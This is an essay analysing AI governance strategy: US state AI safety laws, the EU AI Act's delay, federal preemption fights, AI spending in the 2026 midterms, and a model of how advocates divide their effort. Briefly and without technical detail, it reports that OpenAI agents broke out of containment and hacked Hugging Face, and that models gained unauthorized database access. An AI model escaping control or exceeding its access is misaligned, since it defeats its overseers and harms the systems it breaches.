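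The downside became clearer in 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pho reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, and a loss of control generally counts as a reportable incident only if somebody is hurt. SB 1047 would have required reports of incidents that raised the risk of such harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Wiener is defending his own bill when he says Newsom should have signed SB 1047, but he is right that SB 53 leaves a gap.

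So far the weaker law has not prevented stronger ones. In September 2026 California passed laws that set what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One year is a short time in which to judge lock-in, but the California legislature probably would not have returned to AI so soon if it thought it had already dealt with the subject.

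The experts have also stayed involved. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) advises California on details such as which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports. One of its writers has since joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives those reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead Newsom's expert group, now works at Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has gone to OpenAI. These experts seem to be forming an epistemic community, but some of the people who shaped the rules now work for companies that must obey them.

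### New York and Illinois follow

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the bill close to California's law, and she signed it in December. Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's tech companies, called the alignment "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

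New York's final law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must register with the state and publish a safety framework. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, but the public cannot request the reports under the state's records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The law's definition of loss of control, like California's, requires death or injury, so it would probably not cover a hack like the one on Hugging Face either.

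New York has started preparing for enforcement. Its new AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). The state attorney general announced a separate AI enforcement unit on November 17 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

Illinois passed a similar law in mid-2026, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers of the most advanced models should publish and follow safety frameworks. The laws have spread as smoking ordinances did, but states have mostly copied the compromise, and none has enacted SB 1047.

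### Europe delays its own law

Europe's AI Act had more preparation than any American rule. An expert group began advising the European Commission in 2018, the Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the European Parliament approved it by 523 votes to 46 in March 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

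Support for the EU's AI Act was weaker than the vote suggests. According to Kraus, France first proposed extending the Act to general-purpose models, then joined Germany and Italy in opposing such rules in late 2023. Between those two moves, investors put €105 million into Mistral, a French developer of these models. A Mistral co-founder who had been a minister in President Macron's government warned that compliance costs could kill the company.

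The rules for general-purpose models survived and began to apply in August 2025. But that November, the Commission proposed moving the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. No hostile government had taken over, and Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission when it proposed both the Act and the delay. The Act had years of expert preparation and a lopsided majority behind it, but its own makers still came to doubt its costs before companies had to pay them.

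### Who may regulate AI: the fight since the 2025 Senate vote

The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a moratorium on state AI laws, but by November 2025 Republican leaders in Congress were trying again to preempt those laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. When that attempt also failed, the administration acted without Congress.

On December 11 Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law implicitly overrides a law like Colorado's where the two conflict.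 Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these measures is a statute. EPIC argues that neither the president nor the commission can cancel a state law.

The threats did not stop every state. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump's order, and Illinois passed its law the next year. But the threats may have worked in Colorado, whose 2024 law tried to prevent AI from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. The legislature had already postponed the law when xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice, which EPIC says removes important safety and testing requirements. However, Polis had come to support a federal moratorium by 2025, so Colorado might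 have weakened its law even without the lawsuits.

The industry argues for one national standard because a developer trains one model and offers it to the whole country, so it has to satisfy every state's law. If fifty legislatures define an audit or an incident differently, the company must either produce fifty kinds of paperwork for one product or follow the strictest law everywhere, which could leave people in Texas living under rules that only Californians voted for. Large companies can afford the lawyers but a start-up may not be able to, so the rules protect the biggest firms from competition. They may also slow American developers in a race with China. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Leading the Future, the main pro-industry political network, holds that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China.

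This is a good argument for uniform rules, but it does not show how strict they should be, since a uniform version of SB 1047 would also end the patchwork. States have meanwhile reduced the patchwork somewhat themselves. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard of California, New York and Illinois wherever they operate. That weakens the complaint about safety laws for the largest models, though it does not help a company facing quite different state laws on hiring or chatbots.

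In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill under which the federal government would require audits of the leading developers twice a year and, in exchange, bar states from regulating AI development for three years. House Democrats rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer groups also opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Leicht expected most of the alliance against the moratorium to refuse such a trade.

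The same two members' FRONTIER Act is narrower. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about risks, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the new state laws. States could still protect children and regulate the businesses that use AI. But in an explanation of the bill published in November, after the midterm elections, Trahan instead called for a federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in place. The difference matters because a federal law can combine a weak rule with a bar on stronger state ones, as the 1965 cigarette-labeling law did.

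Neither side is likely to win this fight quickly. Londono (2026) observes in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that a Democratic Congress can refuse to preempt the states and Trump can veto a strict federal law. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, hopes this will push both sides toward light federal rules. They could also pass nothing, which would leave the state laws standing unless a court strikes them down.

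### What the 2026 midterms decided

The November 2026 elections were the first in which groups spent heavily on AI policy. They mostly used super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on a race if they do not coordinate with the candidate. Gage puts the total at $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from pro-industry groups and $44.4 million from groups that want more regulation. Another tracker puts it at $79 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

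Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also relies on industry money, including $40 million that Anthropic gave to the nonprofit behind it. So this was partly a fight between AI companies. Anthropic is what Yandle called a "bootlegger" if the rules it favors hurt its competitors more than itself.

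Their most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could claim it had punished a legislator for regulating AI, but it did not get a representative who opposed regulation. Wiener, who wrote both California bills, won a House seat in November with Public First's help.

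Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and lost all three competitive races that Gage lists. The largest was South Carolina's Senate race, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline," won.

Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned to punish candidates for siding with the AI industry. Together they claim eleven defeats in eleven attempts. Both targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so the eleven claimed defeats involve ten people, nine of them Republicans.

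Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won both chambers of Congress in the 2026 midterms, according to *DNC chair says 'big tent' take in midterm sweep could fuel 2028* (Hallas, 2026) and the tally that Gage cites. Public First supported candidates of both parties who favored AI safety. The Democrats it backed won, while most of the Republicans lost. The same network funded both, so party explains the results better than money does.

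The wave may itself have been partly a reaction to AI. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger about data centers with helping Democrats, and 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters asked about one issue often say it mattered. A better test would compare the targeted Republicans with Republicans who held equally competitive seats and faced no AI advertising.

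Votes on data centers are harder to explain by party. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents could choose towns where they expected to win, so the results exaggerate how united the country is. A town that refuses a data center also hasn't decided anything about how companies test their models. The votes show that a large local constituency exists, but its main concerns may be electricity bills, water and land.

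Both groups found encouragement in the results. Leading the Future, which still had more than $20 million, told reporters that it was committed to "a multi-cycle effort and 2028 will show who actually cares". Public First's Brad Carson said, "We showed our might." But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Win rates will not settle whether it works because, as White (2026) explains in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, industry groups often back candidates who were going to win anyway. Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, claimed 86 winners in 93 races but won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

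### Did early advocates tie the issue to one party?

A month after Trump's 2024 victory, Leicht (2024) argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, an essay for Tech Policy Press, that AI safety advocates had misused their first policy window, partly by stumbling into partisan alliances. In Leicht's account, they had helped save a huge bill in Europe full of concessions to civil society groups that the right disliked. In California, critics could present the actors' union as a group that just wanted less AI. Biden's order had no protection when his opponents turned against it.

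In April 2025 Ted Cruz accused an AI policy nonprofit of pushing safety standards that matched what he called "Biden-era censorship around race and gender". Kraus believes many Republicans think "AI safety" is a euphemism for left-wing social policy. Some safety documents did cover misinformation and diversity, so the connection has some basis.

But partisanship explains only part of the retreat. France turned against strict rules for general-purpose models a year before Trump's reelection. In 2025, Republican Texas and Utah passed AI laws, and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Obernolte has since backed a bill requiring safety disclosures. Leicht conceded that SB 1047 had sincere supporters from across the political spectrum. It is also hard to see how advocates could have avoided working with Biden while he was president. They could have asked Congress for a modest statute,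 but nobody has shown that it would have passed.

The charge may fit 2026 better than 2023. Gage describes the groups that targeted mostly Republican candidates as wanting to make Democrats the party that stands up to AI money. Public First's attempt to build a group of pro-safety Republicans in Congress mostly failed. If Democrats pass AI laws alone, they will do so with the kind of one-party majority whose laws Ragusa and Birkhead found most likely to be repealed.

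### Did they regulate what did not yet exist?

Leicht's second criticism was that advocates asked for rules about dangers that had not yet appeared. Politicians remember dire scenarios but forget the careful hedges that came with them. Some officials left early meetings thinking the risk of AI-made pathogens was more urgent than it was, and when evidence suggested that current models added little to that risk, the people who had warned them lost credibility. The drawbacks of such rules are also immediate, while the benefits arrive years later, if at all. Leicht would have used the first window to build and protect expert institutions like the AI Safety Institutes, whose recommendations would have influence when the dangers became concrete.

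Ziosi and colleagues write that risks that were hypothetical when California passed SB 53 are now documented, since models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. Leicht acknowledged that his timing argument depended on dangers growing gradually. Waiting for evidence is a poor plan if the first big accident could leave no chance to respond. He said that advocates who believed they had only one chance should have pushed harder.

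SB 53 partly responds to the same worry. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may entrench bad rules and acting late may leave people unprotected. A law that mainly makes companies disclose what they know should reduce this problem, because later lawmakers can use the disclosures, and that is a sensible reason to begin with transparency. But the law did not require anyone to report the hack on Hugging Face, which was the sort of evidence lawmakers needed.

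That gap partly supports Leicht's charge, though in a different form. The drafters correctly foresaw that companies might lose control of AI agents, but they had to guess what an early incident would look like, and they set the threshold at death or injury. His own remedy has also had mixed results. The American institute still exists, as he would have hoped, but the next administration easily changed its name and purpose.

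### What time has not yet tested

None of these rules is old enough to show whether it will last. Among the rules in the table, only Biden's order was in force when a new president from the other party took office. The new president revoked it, but it also had the weakest legal form, so we can infer little about statutes from its revocation.

SB 53 will face its first test, a mild one, in January 2027, when Newsom leaves office. The RAISE Act takes effect the same month. Both laws are entering the decade when repeal is most likely, and both depend on a computing threshold that could become obsolete. The audit requirements and the federal floor are even newer, and one of them is only a proposal.

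The third test may give results sooner than the first. By the end of 2027 California will have two years of safety frameworks and incident reports, and researchers could check whether any of them led a company to delay a model or the state to change a rule.

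## How AI governance advocates might divide their effort

Advocates have to divide their money and staff now, before any AI rule is old enough to show which route works better. A simple model can at least identify which facts determine how best to divide them.

### Five inputs

Suppose a group can spend its budget in one of two ways. It can build a coalition to pass a rule soon, or it can do groundwork, meaning years of research, persuasion and drafting before anyone tries to pass a better rule. Five numbers determine what each choice is worth:

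- H is the number of years from now during which a rule can still matter.
- d is the delay, in years, before the rule passes.
- p is the chance that it passes.
- s is its strength, from 0 for a useless rule to 1 for one that does everything its supporters want.
- h is the yearly rate at which opponents undo such rules. At 0.05, about 5% of the surviving rules disappear each year.

Expected value = p × s × (1 − e^(−h(H−d))) / h

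The fraction after s is the average number of useful years the rule stays in force. The rule can be useful for at most H − d years, and the chance that it still exists t years after passing is e^(−ht). Adding up those chances over the H − d years gives the fraction. Multiplying it by p and s gives the expected years of a full-strength rule. If the delay is longer than H, the value is zero.

The inputs in this example are invented:

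| | d | p | s | h | Value if H = 10 | Value if H = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 2.1 |
| Groundwork | 8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 8.2 |

The coalition does better if rules will matter for only ten years, because groundwork takes eight of those years. If rules will matter for forty years, groundwork is worth about four times as much. The two are equal when this period, H, is about 11 years.

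### What each side would change

People who disagree about strategy would put different numbers into the formula. Segerie, for instance, wants to persuade only about 1,000 people, which should take less time than persuading a generation of intellectuals.

| Change to the example | Who might argue for it | Groundwork overtakes when H is about |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 11 years |
| Groundwork takes 4 years | Segerie | 6 years |
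| Groundwork takes 30 years | Keynes, who thought new ideas needed a generation | 37 years |
| The coalition's rule is twice as strong, or twice as likely to pass | Green-Lowe | 17 years |
| Opponents undo the coalition's rule at 1% a year | Freitas-Groff, from his data on narrow wins | 12 years |
| Opponents undo the coalition's rule at 15% a year | Hayek, who expected officials to weaken rules they did not believe in | 10 years |

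The last two rows show that even a large change in h barely moves the crossover, which is surprising because much of the argument between the two routes is about which rules last. Over a decade or so, the delay and the strength of the rule matter more than its durability. Durability makes more difference over forty years. If opponents undid the coalition's rule at a rate of only 1% a year, it would be worth 3.9 instead of 2.1 over that period, which is still less than half the value of groundwork.

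Leicht's objection, that the right AI rule keeps changing, concerns s. One way to include it is to assume that every rule also has a 10% chance of becoming obsolete each year. This hardly moves the crossover, but over forty years it reduces the value of groundwork from 8.2 to 2.6 and that of the coalition from 2.1 to 0.8. A group that expects rules to become obsolete should put some effort into getting them updated, whichever route it prefers.

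Friedman and Kingdon would object to treating p as fixed. In their view, p is close to zero in most years and jumps when a policy window opens, so neither group can choose its d.

### When each route needs the other

In the example, each route succeeds or fails on its own. Suppose instead that a rule can pass only if someone has prepared a workable proposal and someone has the power to get it adopted. If x is the share of effort that goes to groundwork, the chance of success is proportional to x(1 − x). This product is largest, at 0.25, when the split is even. With 90% of the effort on groundwork, it is 0.09, about a third of the maximum.

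An even split is best only if groundwork and political power matter equally. If political power matters more, groundwork should get a smaller share. For example, if the chance of success is proportional to x(1 − x)², where x is the share of effort spent on groundwork, the best share for groundwork is one third.

The ideal split also applies to the whole field rather than to each organization. If others already devote 80 units of effort to groundwork and 20 to political power, one more unit for political power raises the product by 80, compared with 20 for groundwork. A small new group should then put all its effort into political power.

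A weak rule may also lower the chance of a strong one later. Suppose the field pays for both routes, H is 40 years, and the coalition wins first. The campaign for the weak rule is worth 2.1, but the strong rule would be worth about 27 if it passed. The weak rule has a 30% chance of passing, so every percentage point it takes off the later chance costs about 0.08. The campaign does net harm only if a weak rule would cut the later chance from 30% to about 5% or less. (The true threshold is a little less extreme, because a strong rule would replace the weak one and the two should not both count.)

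Most weak smoking laws probably did not reduce the chances of stronger ones that much. A weak law that preempts stronger ones could, since it might cut their chances to zero. That would be a loss of 2.5, and the coalition would have done better if the weak law had failed. But if H is only ten years, giving up any chance of the strong rule is a loss of less than 0.2, against a gain of 0.87. Advocates who expect powerful AI soon can therefore accept a preemptive law that would be a mistake if they had decades to wait.

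### How many years are left?

The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed development. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their main new evidence was an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had in the past.

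A larger panel expects a much longer wait. In an April and May survey reported in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, said 2047. Forecasters on the website Metaculus were in between, with a February 2026 forecast of a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

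These forecasts use different definitions, but suppose each milestone marked the end of the period when a rule could matter. If that period ends at the close of 2027, H is about one year. Both routes are then worth nothing in the example, because even the coalition needs a year to pass its rule. If the period ends at the close of 2033, the coalition is worth 0.62 and groundwork is worth nothing. If it ends at the close of 2050, groundwork is worth 4.4 and the coalition 1.6.

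Past errors give some reason to discount the longest forecasts. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters had underestimated that progress most, and experts had underestimated it less. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. But most forecasters, including Todd, had correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment and economic output so far. The slow forecasts may be more accurate about AI's effects on society, which rules are often meant to control.

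The short forecasts change too often for an eight-year program to be redesigned around each update. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 in one quarter. The group's forecasts changed little in August, but METR's report then implied that AI was speeding up progress by an amount that even the group's most aggressive forecast, less than three months old, had given under a 4% chance.

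Uncertainty about H is also no reason to plan for the middle of the range. If H is either 7 or 24 years, the coalition in the example is the better bet only for someone more than 82% sure that H is 7, because groundwork is worth so much more if H is 24. That threshold assumes every year counts equally. It drops to about 71% if all that matters is whether a rule is in force when powerful AI arrives. Either way, someone who thinks AGI by 2033 is only slightly more likely than not should still do a good deal of groundwork.

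None of these dates is really H. If companies or AI systems become too powerful for governments to restrain, rules may stop mattering soon after AGI, or even before. If governments stay in charge, a rule passed before AGI could matter more afterward.

A rule can also change H. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the group's forecasts assume AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. A law that slowed development would therefore make them too early. If a coalition's weak rule extended H from 7 years to 12, groundwork that had been worthless would be worth 1.2. For people who expect AGI soon but want a much better rule than they can pass today, gaining time for groundwork may be the best reason to support a coalition.

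### Where the money and people are

Funding for AI safety has grown very quickly. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from the grantmaking platform Manifund, covers 13 funders. Its estimates add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026, though these totals count some money twice because funders give to each other. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), whose $1 billion budget is for catastrophic risks in general.

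The bulletin does not divide this money between groundwork and coalitions, and much of it has little to do with regulation. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical safety research, security and building the field, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. Manifund puts the figure for 2025 at $351 million. Coefficient Giving's earlier *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects offered money for research, training and general support for organizations. Most of that sounds like groundwork, although general support can also pay for advocacy.

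The $44.4 million that groups favoring more regulation spent on the 2026 midterms equals only about 2% of what the 13 funders expected to give that year. Election spending was also concentrated on a few races. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that about 40% of the $50.7 million that Leading the Future and Public First spent on the primaries was for or against Alex Bores. Just before the general election, only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing the same investigation, quotes Bores as saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, some election spending also shapes ideas, though it is an expensive way to do so.

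Segerie cites an estimate of about 500 people in some 45 organizations working on AI safety governance worldwide, and thinks only about a fifth of them do advocacy. By contrast, the UN climate convention has admitted 3,907 nongovernmental organizations as observers. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, 84 with industry and 12 with civil society. Segerie would like at least as many advocates as researchers, and perhaps three times as many.

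Leaders in the field seem to agree on the direction. Segerie notes that advocacy and policy were among the top priorities in a February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders at a summit on existential risk. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, an appeal for a Longview Philanthropy fund, lists US policy advocacy as an underfunded area. But people invited to such a summit are more likely than most to expect AGI soon, so their priorities partly reflect a low estimate of H. We also can't tell from a call for more advocacy funding how much would be enough.

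The right number of advocates also depends on allies. Suppose 100 of the 500 people are advocates and 400 do groundwork. If unions, child safety groups and others supply as much useful pressure as another 300 advocates, advocacy and groundwork are already equal, and the current split is optimal under the x(1 − x) model. If those allies are pushing for something else, the optimum under the model requires moving 150 people from groundwork to advocacy. Nobody has measured how much of this pressure helps with the rules that AI safety groups want, and measuring it would be more useful than counting job titles again.

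Money is easier to move than people. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient Giving, says that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, most of which would otherwise go unspent. Recruiters have reason to stress the shortage, but others in the field report shortages of people too. Segerie says that applications to AI safety training programs have multiplied, but that lobbyists still have no training route. If training a good lobbyist takes three years, a coalition that has to train its own has a d of at least three rather than one.

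A few people can sometimes achieve a lot, though. Samuel Buteau, the only person working on Canada for the campaign group ControlAI, got members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement on superintelligence, and parliamentary hearings followed. Hearings are a long way from legislation, but ControlAI needed only one person to reach the lawmakers who would have to pass it.

### Who should do which job

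Even if the field needs more advocates, its best researchers may not be the people who should switch. In a year, a researcher might be able to write four good papers or hold twenty useful meetings, while an advocate could manage one paper or fifteen meetings. Although the researcher is better at both, a paper takes the researcher as long as five meetings and the advocate as long as fifteen, so the researcher should write and the advocate should hold the meetings. This principle, which economists call comparative advantage, also applies to organizations. A union can threaten to campaign against a senator, and a technical institute can assess whether a proposed safety test would work, but neither could easily do the other's job.

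The law also limits who can do what. In the United States, charities that can receive tax-deductible gifts may not support or oppose candidates, and they may lobby only within limits. Under the test that many choose, a charity may spend 20% of its first $500,000 on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of anything beyond that, up to $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $2 million could therefore spend $250,000 on lobbying, but no more than a quarter of that on urging the public to contact legislators. A charity with a budget of $17 million reaches the $1 million ceiling, which is just under 6% of its budget.

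Nonprofits can do more within these limits than many researchers assume. Comments on an agency's proposed rule generally don't count as lobbying, and neither does a balanced analysis of a bill, even if it reaches a conclusion. Private foundations pay a heavy tax on money they earmark for lobbying, but they can give general support to a charity that lobbies. "Social welfare" nonprofits may lobby without limit and do some election work, though their donors get no tax deduction. In England and Wales, a charity may campaign to change a law if this serves its charitable purpose, but it may not back a party.

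Advocates often divide the work among a research charity, a separate lobbying organization, and a super PAC for elections. Donors can also restrict how their gifts are used. Sledge reports that Anthropic gave money to the nonprofit behind Public First on the condition that it not pay for elections. Such a condition may achieve little if the gift frees other money for campaigning.

Separate legal bodies do not fully protect a research group's reputation. Suppose a think tank's analysis adds 2 percentage points to the chance of each of ten good bills. If it campaigns for one of them, it adds another 5 points to that bill's chance. But politicians in one party then stop reading its work, which halves its effect on the other nine bills, a total loss of 9 points. These numbers are invented too, and a group that nobody listens to has much less to lose. A group that expects H to be short also has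 less reason to save its credibility for later bills.

Segerie takes the problem seriously because his own think tank, CeSIA, gets invited to technical and diplomatic meetings partly for its reputation among officials as a serious organization. He thinks groups that only do advocacy hit a "glass ceiling" in international institutions. He proposes that some groups advise officials from inside while others press them from outside, as happens in older policy fields. That seems right for the field as a whole, but every group can also use it as an excuse to leave the blunt message to others. CeSIA once removed the page about AI risks from its website to look more institutional, which Segerie now thinks was a mistake.

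An advocacy group's funding can damage its credibility as much as taking sides. Manifund reports that some funders try to prevent this. Astralis accepts nothing from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI companies, it now gives the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that it has no financial stake in the policies its grantees recommend. But the second-largest funder in the bulletin for 2026 is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. A think tank funded by the foundation may do honest work and still have trouble convincing a skeptical senator that its view of an AI bill is independent.
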